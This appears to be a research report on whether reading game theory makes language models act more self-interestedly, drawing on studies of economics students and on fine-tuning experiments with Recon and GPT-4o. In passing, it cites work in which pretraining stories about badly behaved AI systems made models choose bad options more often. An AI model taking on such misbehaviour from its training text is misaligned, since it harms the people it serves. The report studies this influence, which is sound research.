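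Near the threshold, a small change in belief has a large effect. If every hunter puts that chance at 0.8, the stag is worth 3.2 on average and they all hunt it. If a plausible article on human selfishness then lowers their estimates to 0.7, the stag is worth only 2.8 and they all switch to hares. This result is far worse than the article's mildly pessimistic claim predicted. The same article would not change their choice in the repeated game above, where a 20% chance is enough.

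Skyrms complains that rational choice theory doesn't explain how or why hare hunters might change their beliefs about one another. For language models, the training text is an obvious candidate for what could cause such a change.

### Four routes from text to behaviour

Text could improve a model's equilibrium skill by teaching it to compute equilibria. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, compare two students before a game theory exam. One has memorised that both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma and can't solve the game once the payoffs change. The other has equilibrium skill because they have learned what a Nash equilibrium is and can find one in a new game. This skill would make a model better at achieving its goals, whatever they are, so a generous model could become more effective at helping others, and a selfish one might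 start to cooperate in open-ended games where it used to defect.

A model could also learn from text how an agent like itself acts. When a prompt tells a model that it is an AI assistant, its response draws on what its training text associates with AI assistants. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found that adding stories and reports about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems to pretraining changed how often models chose the bad option. Game theory textbooks are a less direct case because they describe "Row", "Column" and "the rational player". A model would have to treat itself as one of these characters for the description to affect its behaviour. It might do so more readily when a prompt calls it a player or a rational agent than when a prompt calls it an assistant.

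Text could also change what a model expects of others. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of a model on different descriptions of what people use chatbots for, and the copies then treated people differently in trust games. A textbook that assumes every player is selfish could similarly lead a model to expect more selfishness from people, although authors who assume selfishness to simplify a proof are not claiming that most people are selfish.

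Finally, developers could reward a model for equilibrium answers during reinforcement learning. The model wouldn't need to have read much game theory, because the training reinforces whatever produces the answer marked correct. If an exercise makes clear that the payoffs include everything a player cares about, marking "defect" as correct rewards only skill at solving the game. But when the payoffs are dollars, it also rewards ignoring how much money the other player gets.

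The routes make different predictions about where play should change.

| Route | Play should change in | Play should stay much the same in |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to compute equilibria | Unfamiliar payoff tables; long games with a known end | The trustee's decision whether to return money |
| Learning how an agent like oneself acts | The trustee's decision; the ultimatum responder's decision; the single prisoner's dilemma | Predictions about human players |
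| Learning what to expect of others | The stag hunt; the investor's decision; ultimatum offers; open-ended prisoner's dilemmas | The trustee's and the responder's decisions |
| Being rewarded for equilibrium answers | Any game that looks like an exercise | The same choice told as an ordinary story, unless the habit spreads |

These predictions are rough. Expectations about the opponent shouldn't matter to a selfish player in a single prisoner's dilemma, but they could matter a great deal to a player who likes to return kindness and dislikes being cheated. Such a player might defect after reading that everybody else does. The routes can also work together, because a model that learns "rational players defect" may apply the claim both to itself and to its opponent. A fall in the cooperation rate is therefore weak evidence for any particular route unless the experimenters also ask the model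 for its predictions, or test it in a role where expectations hardly matter, such as the trustee in a trust game.

### Reasons to expect little effect

Game theorists often present mutual defection as a misfortune, and Rasmusen admits that the result for games of fixed length contradicts what many people think of as real-world behaviour. Textbooks that describe defection without recommending it could still change a model's behaviour, because models don't learn only from explicit advice. Tice and colleagues attribute their results to out-of-context learning, in which a model takes in statements of fact during training and then acts on them in quite different settings. However, their documents described AI systems making choices, and a model is less likely to apply a proof about players called Row and Column to itself.

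Textbooks are also a small part of the training text. If each of Google Scholar's 49,600 results for "prisoner's dilemma" were a full article of 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), they would contain about half a billion tokens in total. That estimate is generous, since many of the results mention the game only in passing. Tice and colleagues pretrained their models on 500 billion tokens, which is modest by current standards, and half a billion would be 0.1% of that. To get their effects, they added about ten times as much, roughly 1% of the training text.

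But a model's response probably depends most on the training text that resembles the prompt, so game theory's share of all text may be the wrong measure. Two-by-two payoff tables hardly ever appear in novels or news reports, so most of the text that resembles them is game theory. If this is right, textbooks could strongly influence a model that faces a labelled payoff table and have almost no effect on the same model when it helps two flatmates divide the washing-up. Experiments that use only payoff tables would then overestimate the effect on ordinary work.

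Later training, which aims to make assistants helpful and considerate, may also override any effect of the textbooks. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, it weakened the effects of pretraining but did not remove them. Those experiments used text about AI systems and small models, with 6.9 billion parameters, and the result could easily differ for game theory text in a larger model.

The remaining objection is that training text, including the economics literature, also records how people actually play. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled about 157,000 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma. Each person played several games, many of which ended after a random number of rounds. In the first round of their first game, people cooperated 51% of the time when δ was high enough to make cooperation an equilibrium,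 and 34% when it wasn't. By the seventh game, the figures were 49% and 14%. With practice, then, people moved towards defection when the theory predicted it. When the theory allowed both cooperation and defection, they split about evenly, and they cooperated more when cooperation required less trust. A model that learned these results would have no reason to predict that people always defect.

### Homo silicus, the rival prediction

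If models learn mainly from records of people, they should play like people. Horton and colleagues make the best-known case for this. They call the language model *homo silicus* and describe it as an implicit computational model of a human being. They propose that economists use it as they have long used homo economicus, by giving it money, information and preferences, putting it in a situation and seeing what it does.

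Horton and colleagues argue that a model learns about social life explicitly, from the theories and experimental results in the social science literature, and implicitly, from everything else that people write when they haggle, complain, review a product or explain a decision. The implicit sources include plenty of self-interest. Horton and colleagues cite the Book of Proverbs, in which a buyer says "It's no good" and then goes off to boast about the purchase. So a model that bargains selfishly could have learned to do so from text much older than economics, rather than from economists.

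A ten-round prisoner's dilemma is a good test of the rival predictions. Homo economicus defects from the first round when it plays another of its kind. A model that plays like a person should often cooperate early and stop near the end. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe this late drop in cooperation as a hallmark of games with a fixed length. A model that developers have trained to be considerate no matter what might still cooperate in round ten, even though it has nothing left to gain by cooperating.

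Horton and colleagues' experiments only partly support the prediction of human-like behaviour. They had four models from around 2024 play dictator games, in which one player chooses between two divisions of money. The games came from a well-known 2002 paper by Charness and Rabin that was almost certainly in the training text. With no further instructions, the models' choices differed considerably from those of the human subjects. Llama-3-70B seemed more selfish, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek tended to choose the division with the larger total. Training on text about the experiment had evidently not made the models behave like its subjects, and three of the four didn't behave like homo economicus either.

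The models did much better when the prompt gave them a character. When told "You only care about your own payoff", they nearly always took the larger sum for themselves, and they followed instructions to care about the total payoff almost as reliably. The researchers then looked for the mixture of characters that best matched the human choices. For every model, selfish characters made up slightly more than half the mixture, and characters who cared about the total made up most of the rest. On a second set of games with a different structure, the mixtures' average squared error was about half that of the models without characters (0.094 against 0.182).

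This is good evidence that models can simulate people when a researcher sets them up to do so. It is weaker evidence about the case that matters here, an agent sent to negotiate with no character specified. It also shows that one sentence in a prompt can be enough to make a model act like homo economicus.

Another of their experiments suggests that skill and self-interest can develop separately. Following a study by Ryan Oprea, they asked models to value sets of 100 boxes, some of which held money. In one version the player received the average of all the boxes, so there was no risk and finding the correct value required only arithmetic. People make systematic errors even in this version. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, the weaker models, made similar errors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek mostly gave the correct value, but clearly showed the human pattern of errors when the prompt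 told them that they were very bad at maths. By default, the more capable models therefore calculated more like homo economicus, yet the same three had favoured the larger total over their own payoff in the dictator games.

Horton and colleagues discuss performativity by name, citing MacKenzie. They accept that models may behave in line with the theories they have read, and argue that this could even be useful if the theories are correct. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict people, but it is a problem for anyone using the simulated people to test the theory, since the theory may have helped to produce the data. For an agent acting on somebody's behalf, it doesn't matter whether the theory describes people correctly. The owner wants the agent to get a good result, which in a stag hunt or a long business relationship may require more trust than the simplest theory allows.

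### Performativity applied to language models

MacKenzie's grades of performativity can be applied to language models with some adjustment. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) already applies them to machine learning, and argues that systems in use are at least effectively performative because their predictions change what people do. That paper compares the machine-learning system to the option formula that traders used in Chicago. In this report, game theory corresponds to the formula and the language model corresponds to the traders.

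Generic performativity requires only that developers train models on game theory or that agents use it in their work, which certainly happens already. Horton and colleagues think models have trained on most, if not all, published social science. A negotiating agent that mentions Nash equilibria to its owner would be another example. Neither example shows that the theory changed what an agent did.

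Effective performativity would require only that a model trained on game theory play differently in some way from an otherwise identical model without that training. If the trained model merely took longer to cooperate, or explained its moves in more technical language and accepted different offers as a result, the theory would have changed its play without making the theory's predictions come true.

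Barnesian performativity requires the trained copy to move closer to what the theory predicts. *Performativity Untangled*, a preprint in the philosophy of science, calls the wider category "reflexive" performativity, which covers any effect of a scientific statement on its own subject that makes the statement more or less accurate. Each part of homo economicus needs its own test for the Barnesian kind. For equilibrium skill, the trained copy should find more equilibria in games it has not seen. For self-interest, it should return less money as a trustee when the prompt does not tell it to maximise its payoff. For the expectation of self-interest, it should predict that human trustees will return less.

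The folk theorem limits which games can provide this evidence. If δ is 0.9, constant cooperation and constant defection are both equilibria, so a change from one to the other doesn't move the model towards the theory or away from it. A δ just below the threshold of 0.5 rules out constant cooperation, but taking turns to defect remains an equilibrium down to a δ of 0.25. At a δ of 0.1, the theory rules out all cooperation, because defecting gains at least 1 point now and even a loss of 4 points in every later round would be worth less than half a point today. A fall in cooperation would then be evidence that the model had moved towards the theory. Single rounds and games with a known end are suitable for the same reason.

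Counterperformativity would mean that training on game theory made a model less like homo economicus. This is quite possible, because a chapter on the prisoner's dilemma usually dwells on how much better off both players would be if they cooperated, and a model might learn that lesson better than the proof that rational players defect. It could also happen indirectly, if developers read that rational agents defect, worry about it and train their models to cooperate. A model that cooperates only because developers trained it to be polite would not count, since the theory did not cause the mismatch between its predictions and the model's behaviour.

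The strong grade could also apply to a group of models even if none of them has become more selfish. Suppose that text about rational players lowers every model's estimate of the chance that others will hunt stag from 0.8 to 0.7. When two such models play each other, both hunt hare, which confirms their lower expectations. If records of their games then enter the training text of later models, those models will have better grounds for the same belief. Kumar and colleagues describe a loop of this kind, in which developers publish reports about how people use AI and later models train on them.

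## Evidence from economics students and economists

Since around 1980, economists have been testing whether their own students behave like homo economicus. In most of these experiments, economics students keep more money for themselves than other students do, but researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that people who are already more self-interested choose to study economics (selection). The other is that studying economics makes people more self-interested (a teaching effect, which critics of the discipline call indoctrination). Only a teaching effect would count as performativity. Comparing economists with other people can't establish a teaching effect, because selection would produce the same gap.

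### Comparisons between economists and other people

The gap became famous through a public goods experiment that Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames published in 1981. *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) describes the results. In eleven runs, high school students and undergraduates put an average of about 49% of their money into the common pot. In the twelfth, first-year graduate students in economics put in 20%. When Marwell and Ames asked what a fair contribution would be, more than a third of these graduate students refused to answer or gave answers too complicated to classify.

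These groups differed in more than their field of study. Frank and colleagues point out that economics graduate students are mostly male and that, in their own data, men cooperated less than women. *The games economists play* (Gerlach, 2017) also mentions a failed attempt to replicate the result.

In their own experiment, Frank and colleagues had students play a single-round prisoner's dilemma for real money. Students met in groups of three, got to know one another, and then went to separate rooms to choose whether to cooperate with each partner. The experimenters added a random amount to every payment so that nobody could work out afterwards who had defected. Economics majors defected in 60.4% of their choices and other students in 38.8%. Skill at finding the equilibrium probably doesn't explain the difference, since the experimenters briefed everyone thoroughly on the game and had them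 complete a questionnaire to show that they understood it. The economics majors may instead have cared less about their partners or been less willing to cooperate with people they expected to defect.

Outside the laboratory, the gap is less consistent. Frank and colleagues surveyed professors in 23 disciplines and received 576 usable replies. Economists were more than twice as likely as any other group to give nothing to charity. Yet economists as a whole gave 91% of what their estimated incomes would predict, and they reported volunteering slightly more hours than average. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen left unsealed letters containing $10 in university classrooms. The return rate was 25 percentage points higher in economics classes than in others, according to *Are Economic Majors "Indoctrinated" by Their Education?* (Dzionek-Kozlowska and Neneman, 2022).

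### Student donations in Zurich and Seattle

Researchers can separate selection from teaching by following students through their degrees. The University of Zurich asked every student each semester whether they wanted to give about $4.20 to a fund for needy students and about $3 to a fund for foreign students. Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, examined 96,783 of these decisions, made by 28,586 students between 1998 and 2001. Economics students gave to at least one fund 61.8% of the time, compared with 68.7% for other students.

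New students made their first decision before attending any lectures, and economics students already gave less often than other students (68.0% against 72.8%), so university teaching can't explain this gap. Students from high schools that specialised in economics gave less, but a gap remained after Frey and Meier controlled for that.

If studying economics made students less generous, the gap should grow during the degree. Consistent with this, economics students in the main stage of the degree, which begins after about two years, were 6.9 percentage points less likely to give than the general pattern across subjects would predict. But many students fail the exams that come before this stage, and those who pass may have been less generous all along. Frey and Meier therefore compared each student's later decisions with the same student's earlier ones, using the 7,129 students who had changed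 their minds at least once, and found no detectable effect of an extra semester of economics.

After those exams, economics students at Zurich specialised in either business economics or political economics (what American universities call economics). The political economists studied the most theory, but they gave more often than the business economists (66.0% against 54.2%). The difference was similar before they specialised, when 73% of future political economists and 61% of future business economists gave. If theory made people selfish, the political economists should have given less often than the business economists.

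Bauman and Rose (2011) did a similar study at the University of Washington, using more than 65,000 observations of student donations. Economics majors gave less than other students, and their courses did not appear to change this. But students majoring in other subjects gave less after taking economics courses. Bauman summarises the study on his website, Stand-Up Economist.

The result for non-majors is the best sign of a teaching effect in the donation data, but it has two weaknesses. *The rapid evolution of homo economicus* (Ifcher and Zarghamee, 2018) points out that the students who choose economics courses may be the ones most easily influenced by them. It is also unclear what the donations measure. One recipient was a group that campaigned for lower tuition fees, and the economist Steven Landsburg objected that concern for taxpayers might lead a student not to donate. Bauman accepts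 that this is possible but finds it implausible. If Landsburg is right, though, an economics course could reduce donations by changing students' views on subsidies, without making them more selfish.

### A short lesson and a whole course

A degree covers so much that these studies can't show which part of economics matters. To isolate one small part, Ifcher and Zarghamee had 276 students at Santa Clara University play several games for money, read a short lesson on a screen, and then play the games again. They assigned the lessons at random, which rules out selection.

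One lesson explained how people "should" play. It introduced the assumptions that everyone is self-interested and tries to maximise their own payment, and applied them to the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma. The control lesson only explained how economists represent games. The table shows average play before and after each lesson. Dictators in this experiment could divide $20 however they liked.

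| | Lesson on how to play | Control lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game: offer out of $20 | $8.76 → $4.70 | $8.37 → $7.76 |
| Ultimatum game: lowest acceptable offer | $4.37 → $2.65 | $4.69 → $4.01 |
| Dictator game: gift out of $20 | $4.89 → $3.10 | $5.07 → $4.72 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: defection | 59% → 82% | 63% → 74% |
| Public goods game: contribution out of $20 | $6.99 → $5.99 | $6.83 → $6.45 |

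The how-to-play lesson clearly reduced ultimatum offers, lowest acceptable offers and dictator gifts. Its effect on defection was borderline statistically significant, and its effect on public goods contributions was not significant. The drop in dictator gifts is the most informative result. The lesson did not mention the dictator game, and dictators have no opponent whose response they need to predict, so the smaller gifts suggest greater self-interest.

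Ifcher and Zarghamee taught another group how people actually play, including that proposers in one experiment had offered about 45% of their money. This lesson had almost no effect on how the students played, so hearing about economics and games was not enough by itself to make them more selfish.

Some students may simply have been following instructions. The lesson was headed "How to play games such as those you just played", and the students played the same games again right after it. Ifcher and Zarghamee tried to limit this pressure, but they note that instructors may have a similar influence in real courses.

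The advice also left proposers earning about as much as those who had read the control lesson, because responders accepted about 66% of their offers after the lesson, down from 82%. The responders facing the advised proposers earned roughly half as much as the control group's responders. Many responders still refused low offers, although accepting any offer was their dominant strategy according to the lesson.

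Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, tested the effect of a whole semester of economics by comparing students in four intermediate microeconomics courses at the University of Massachusetts Amherst with students in a nutrition course. Of the 295 enrolled students, 207 completed a survey at both the start and the end of the semester, according to Girardi (2024) in *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*. The students played for real money in a trust game and a dictator game involving charities, and could earn more by correctly guessing what other students would do.

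The researchers estimated the effect of the courses by a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change among economics students − change among nutrition students

For example, if gifts fell by 50 cents among the economics students and 40 cents among the nutrition students, the estimated effect would be a fall of 10 cents. The method removes any initial gap between the groups and any change that affected both equally, such as tiredness at the end of the semester. It assumes that without the economics courses the two groups would have changed by the same amount.

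Girardi and colleagues found that taking an economics course had no discernible effect on students' self-interest or on their beliefs about other people's self-interest, whatever the course content. According to extracts in Conversable Economist's *Maybe Studying Economics Does Not Make You Selfish* (2024), the economics students were less generous than the nutrition students at the start but more inclined to return trust. These differences were small and did not change during the semester.

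The study could have missed a modest effect. *Does Economics Make you Selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2019), a set of slides on an earlier version, gave a standard error of 0.13 standard deviations for one of the survey's political questions. If the estimates for the games were about as precise, an effect smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation would not have been statistically significant. The short lesson at Santa Clara reduced dictator gifts by only slightly more than that, roughly 0.3 standard deviations. The Amherst result is still good evidence against a large effect of a semester's teaching.

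Dzionek-Kozlowska and Neneman looked for a teaching effect by checking whether the students who had learned the most theory were the most selfish. They had 208 economics students and 78 others at the University of Lodz in Poland play a public goods game. The economics students contributed less than the others, but second-year students contributed about as much as first-years. Contributions were also unrelated to exam marks, including marks on the game theory questions.

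Girardi and colleagues suggest that the effects of brief exposure may be temporary, which could explain why a short lesson would have more effect than a semester. The Santa Clara results fit this idea, because students who had already studied game theory or economics responded to the lesson at least as strongly as the others. If their courses had permanently changed how they played, the lesson should have affected them less.

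Economics courses also teach much that works against the lesson of self-interest. Students may come to see self-interest as a simplifying assumption, and Girardi notes that they may learn how much markets depend on honesty and reciprocity. Frey and Meier suggest that economics students may also treat a laboratory game as a kind of IQ test and give the equilibrium as the correct answer, without behaving that way in ordinary life.

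Two experiments suggest that the effects can last longer and extend beyond games. In a Canadian study mentioned by Frey and Meier, Blais and Young gave students a 10 to 12 minute introduction to the rational choice model of voting. In this model, people weigh the costs of voting against the benefits, and a single vote hardly ever decides an election. The introduction lowered the students' turnout in a national election by 7 percentage points.

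The other experiment used Yale Law School's random assignment of first-term students to instructors. Some instructors emphasise incentives and efficiency, while others draw on philosophy or history. Some months or years after that term, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2009), in *Exposure to Ideology and Distributional Preferences*, had 67 students divide tokens with a stranger at varying costs of giving. Students of the economics-minded instructors put more weight on their own payoffs than students of the humanists did. They also cared more about the total payoff, and cut their spending on the other person when giving became more expensive.

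The Yale study is the best evidence that a whole course can increase self-interest, because the students did not choose their instructors. But the study is small, with only 21 students who had economics-minded instructors and no humanists, and 19 who had humanists and no economics-minded instructors. The students also moved only partly towards homo economicus, who does not care about the total payoff. They favoured a larger total, as three language models did in Horton and colleagues' dictator games.

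### What economists expect of other people

Studying economics could also change what students expect of others, and lower expectations could make a fair-minded person less generous. Gerlach tested this with 165 students at a British university. A proposer split £12 with a receiver, and a judge could then pay £2 to overrule the split and choose another. Everyone played all three roles and, before making an offer, stated how much they expected to receive.

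Economics students offered £2.83 on average, while arts and science students offered almost £4.80. All three groups thought a fair offer would be a little over £5. But economics students expected to receive only £2.88, compared with £4.21 for arts students and £3.98 for science students. Gerlach estimates that these expectations accounted for about 53% of the gap in offers.

However, people who plan to be selfish may assume that others will be too, and asking about expectations first doesn't entirely rule this out. The judges' choices also suggest that expectations don't fully explain the difference. When judges saw an offer they themselves considered unfair, economics students overruled it 16% of the time, arts students 48% and science students 60%. The judge moves last and doesn't have to predict anyone's choice, so keeping the £2 looks more like self-interest, although Gerlach argues that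 people feel less obliged to enforce a norm if they think others ignore it.

Gerlach tested each student only once and so could not tell whether economics courses had lowered their expectations. Espín, Correa and Ruiz-Villaverde (2022), in *Economics students*, compared first-year and later students in a survey of 600 people at the University of Granada. Economics and business students reported less concern than other students about people poorer than themselves, even in their first year. They were also more likely to agree that higher unemployment benefits make fewer people willing to work, but only after the first year. Espín and colleagues conclude that students choose these degrees because of their existing preferences but learn their beliefs about others while studying.

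That conclusion would explain why teaching effects seem to appear mostly in games that involve predicting other people. But it rests on a single question about benefits, and Espín and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may reflect free-market politics instead of a low opinion of human motives. They also compared different students in different years. Girardi and colleagues tracked individual students, though only for one semester, and measured their expectations more directly. They found no clear change.

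Sokolov and Libman (2026), in *Is Homo Economicus Performative?*, studied people with much longer exposure to theory. They had 1,019 academic economists in Russia play an online beauty contest, a game that Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) also gave to language models in *Strategizing with AI*. Some of the country's economists accept the international mainstream, while others reject it in favour of a native tradition and usually deny that theories of rational, self-interested agents apply everywhere. Comparing these two groups avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between economists and people in other professions.

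A beauty contest shows what players expect of others but almost nothing about how selfish they are, because a player who would give the prize to charity should pick the same number as one who would keep it. A player should pick 0, the equilibrium, only if they expect everyone else to reason all the way to it. If mainstream theory had made its followers expect other people to be more rational, they should have picked lower numbers.

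Sokolov and Libman found no statistical association between accepting mainstream theory and choosing numbers closer to the equilibrium. This result is more informative because selection should also have produced an association, since people who think that others are highly rational are presumably more attracted to theories that assume it. However, mainstream economists may know that hardly anyone picks 0 in these experiments, and this knowledge could have cancelled out the influence of the theory. The game is also only a partial test of whether players expect others to be self-interested. It measures whether they expect others to reason well, and an economist could consider colleagues selfish but poor at reasoning.

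### From students to language models

A language model doesn't choose what it studies, so it can't self-select into economics. But developers choose its training data, perhaps for reasons that also affect its behaviour. A company that wants a tough negotiating agent might train it on extra economics and also reward it for driving hard bargains. Comparing that agent with a general-purpose assistant would have the same flaw as comparing economics graduate students with high school students. Comparing two copies of one model, only one of them trained on the extra economics, avoids this flaw. Researchers could train the other copy on an unrelated subject, much as Girardi and colleagues used a nutrition course.

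Students also arrive at their first lecture with about twenty years of habits and loyalties, which the studies in Zurich and Amherst suggest economics courses do little to change. A model has no preferences before training, and in pretraining it learns from game theory alongside the rest of its data. The weak effects on students therefore don't show that textbooks have weak effects in pretraining.

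Fine-tuning a finished assistant on economics is closer to sending a student on a course, because the assistant already has settled ways of behaving. The Santa Clara lesson is most like advice in a model's prompt. If models are like students in this respect, such advice could change their play considerably, but that change could still be a poor guide to the effects of longer training.

Small effects may also matter more for models than for students. If a course made two students in a hundred stop donating, the Amherst study could not have detected it and few people would care. But a company may run thousands of copies of one model, and a slight change in its weights would affect every copy.

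## Experiments that train models on economics problems and self-interested choices

Two research groups have trained existing language models further on hundreds of solved games and nothing else, then compared how the models played before and after. One group trained a small model to solve economics problems, and it then reached Nash equilibria a little more often. The other trained GPT-4o on the choices of a purely self-interested player. GPT-4o stopped repaying cooperation in the game used for training, but its play in other games changed much less predictably.

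### A model trained to solve economics problems

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like an Economist*, trained a model they called Recon on economics problems. They started with a version of Alibaba's Qwen that had learned to reason step by step from the outputs of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. It had 7 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. They tested this starting model and five others on many types of economics question, then built a set of 1,800 training problems and 300 test problems from the 15 hardest types.

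The largest group of problems, 650 of the 1,800, is about which outcomes players can sustain in a repeated game and which punishments would sustain them. This part of game theory explains how selfish players can cooperate, so the problems do not simply teach defection. Another 250 require backward induction, and only 100 involve finding the Nash equilibria of a payoff table. The rest cover auctions, voting, the logic of economic events and common errors of judgement, such as overvaluing something because you own it.

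One training problem in Zhou and colleagues' paper is about two firms that can either collude on a high price or compete. In round numbers, each earns $98,000 if both collude and $43,000 if both compete. If only one competes, it earns $77,000 and the other earns $56,000. The question is which pattern of choices the firms could sustain for ever. With these numbers, a firm earns more by colluding whatever the other does, so the problem is not a prisoner's dilemma, though it looks like one. Colluding for ever is therefore an equilibrium, however little the firms care about the future. A model that had only memorised "rational firms undercut each other" would get this problem wrong.

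Zhou and colleagues trained the small model in two stages. First, a larger model, QwQ-32B, attempted all 1,800 problems and wrote out its reasoning, and they fine-tuned the small model on the 868 solutions that ended in the right answer. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the small model made several attempts at each problem, and a program gave each attempt 5 points for an exact answer, -3 for a wrong answer and -5 if the program could not find an answer. Training made the attempts that scored above the average for that problem more likely. Without the fine-tuning on worked solutions, reinforcement learning did not fully converge.

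The model solved 145 of the 300 test problems (48.3%) before training, 179 (59.7%) after training on the worked solutions, and 186 after reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues report the last figure as 63.0%, although 186 out of 300 is 62.0%.

They then had each version play each of ten games against itself 20 times and counted how often the result was a Nash equilibrium. None of the training had involved playing against anyone. The share of equilibrium outcomes rose from 59% to 69%. The table shows the number of equilibrium outcomes in each set of 20.

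| Game | Before training | After worked solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Stag hunt | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Battle of the sexes | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Wait-Go | 5 | 14 | 13 |
| Duopoly | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Escalation | 19 | 17 | 20 |
| Monopoly | 19 | 18 | 19 |
| Hot-Cold | 13 | 18 | 19 |
| Draco | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Trigame | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| **All 200 plays** | **118** | **125** | **137** |

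Two games, Wait-Go and Hot-Cold, account for 14 of the 19 extra equilibria. In the other eight games combined, the number of equilibria rose only from 100 to 105 out of 160. In the duopoly, the simultaneous game closest to a business decision, it fell from three to two.

An equilibrium is also not always a good result for the players. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection counts as a success and mutual cooperation as a failure. The model's success rate in that game rose from 95% to 100%, so it was already defecting against itself almost every time before training. In the stag hunt, the rate rose from 50%, which two players tossing coins would also have scored, to 60%. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare count as successes, so we can't tell from the rate whether the model became more or less trusting.

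### Did Recon learn to look for equilibria?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training gave the model a "transferable equilibrium prior", a general tendency to look for mutual best responses, even in games it has never seen. They suggest the reward caused this. The surest way to solve an economics problem correctly is to reason backwards from the end and discard bad moves, and a model that has done this thousands of times may do the same when it plays a game.

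That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With 20 plays per game, a change from ten successes to twelve could easily be luck. The total for all ten games is more reliable, and 19 more successes in 200 plays is probably more than luck. But that result comes from a single trained model, and a second training run might have given a different one.

A bigger problem is that Zhou and colleagues report no comparison model trained for equally long on problems unrelated to economics. Recon got extra practice at careful reasoning, copied solutions from a stronger model and learned to finish with a clear answer. Any of these could have improved its play, and chemistry problems might have worked just as well. Their own results hint that general reasoning training helps. A Qwen model of the same size that had not been trained for reasoning reached equilibrium in only 69 of the 200 plays, while the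 reasoning model that became Recon reached it in 118 before any training on the economics problems. The two models differ in other ways too, but the gap of 49 between them is much larger than the gain of 19 that came with the economics training.

Zhou and colleagues argue that memorisation and brute calculation can't explain the improvement, because the model got no better at nim, a game with a simple mathematical solution. But the model lost every game of nim before and after training, and this doesn't rule out a general improvement in reasoning.

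They also had the models play ten games against GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ten times each. After training, wins rose from 49 to 56 out of 100. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model won all ten times both before and after training. If winning means outscoring the opponent, a player can win that game only by defecting while the other cooperates.

The training did change how the model wrote about games. In one sequential game, the model chose the same move before and after reinforcement learning but explained it differently. The version trained only on worked solutions went through the payoffs informally. After reinforcement learning, the model laid out the subgames and used the terms "backward induction" and "subgame perfect Nash equilibrium".

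All of these results concern skill at finding equilibria. No game in the study isolates a trustee's decision whether to return money, and Zhou and colleagues did not ask the models what they expected of other players. The model already defected against itself in the prisoner's dilemma before training, so that game could show almost no increase in self-interest. A prisoner's dilemma repeated with no fixed end would have been a better test. Over a third of the training problems concern the rewards and punishments that sustain an outcome in repeated play, so a model that had understood them might have cooperated more.

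### GPT-4o's cooperation before training

Lu and colleagues studied self-interest more directly by training GPT-4o on choices that maximise a player's own payoff. They first measured how it played without this training in prisoner's dilemmas where the second player sees the first player's move, and in simple trust and ultimatum games. For each game, they used six sets of payoffs and ran each set 50 times.

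GPT-4o hardly reacted to the payoffs. As second mover in the prisoner's dilemma, it responded to cooperation by cooperating 90% to 100% of the time across payoffs, compared with 15% to 50% for people. Raising the value of a point from $0.50 to $5,000 also made no real difference, although GPT-4o's instructions were to make the decisions it thought would maximise its points.

The wording of the instructions mattered much more. After the first player defected, GPT-4o cooperated only 2% of the time with a prompt that Lu and colleagues had adapted for language models, but 95% of the time with the original instructions for human subjects. This is hard to explain as generosity that responds to circumstances, and it fits their suggestion that the model follows a fixed rule.

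To summarise the choices, they fitted a formula for how much a player values a strategy:

value = (1 − κ) × own expected payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player used the same strategy − α × expected amount behind − β × expected amount ahead

Here α (alpha) measures envy, the dislike of getting less than the other player, and β (beta) measures guilt, the dislike of getting more. κ (kappa) is the weight on a moral concern based on the philosopher Immanuel Kant's view that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. All three values are zero for homo economicus.

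GPT-4o's estimated guilt was 0.61, compared with 0.24 for people. In the hardest of the six prisoner's dilemmas, a second mover who repays cooperation gets 45 points. One who defects gets 90 and leaves the other player with 10, which puts the defector 80 points ahead. With a guilt weight of 0.61, that lead costs about 49 points and makes defection worth only 41, so cooperation is better. With a weight of 0.24, defection is worth about 71. (This leaves out the small effect of κ.)

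### Training homo economicus and homo moralis

Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o, one to choose like homo economicus and the other like homo moralis. Their homo moralis gives equal weight to its own expected payoff and to what it would get if the other player used the same strategy (κ = 0.5). Each copy trained on 400 examples, all sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. Each example contained an instruction to maximise expected payoff (with the moral term added for homo moralis), a description of the game, and a worked solution.

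The solutions also included a forecast. They assumed that 33% of first movers cooperate, that 28% of second movers repay cooperation, and that 11% of second movers cooperate after a defection. These were the average predictions of the human subjects. In one example, T is 90, R is 81, P is 38 and S is 34. The homo economicus solution starts with the second mover. If the first player has cooperated, defecting pays 90 and cooperating pays 81. If the first player has defected, defecting pays 38 and cooperating pays 34. The second mover therefore defects either way. For the first mover, the expected payoffs are:

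cooperate: 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16

defect: 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72

A purely self-interested first mover cooperates because there is a fair chance that the other player isn't purely self-interested and will repay the favour. If it expected every second mover to be purely self-interested, it would defect, because it would expect 38 from defecting and only 34 from cooperating. It switches to defecting when the expected chance of repayment falls below about 21%, which is not far from the assumed 28%.

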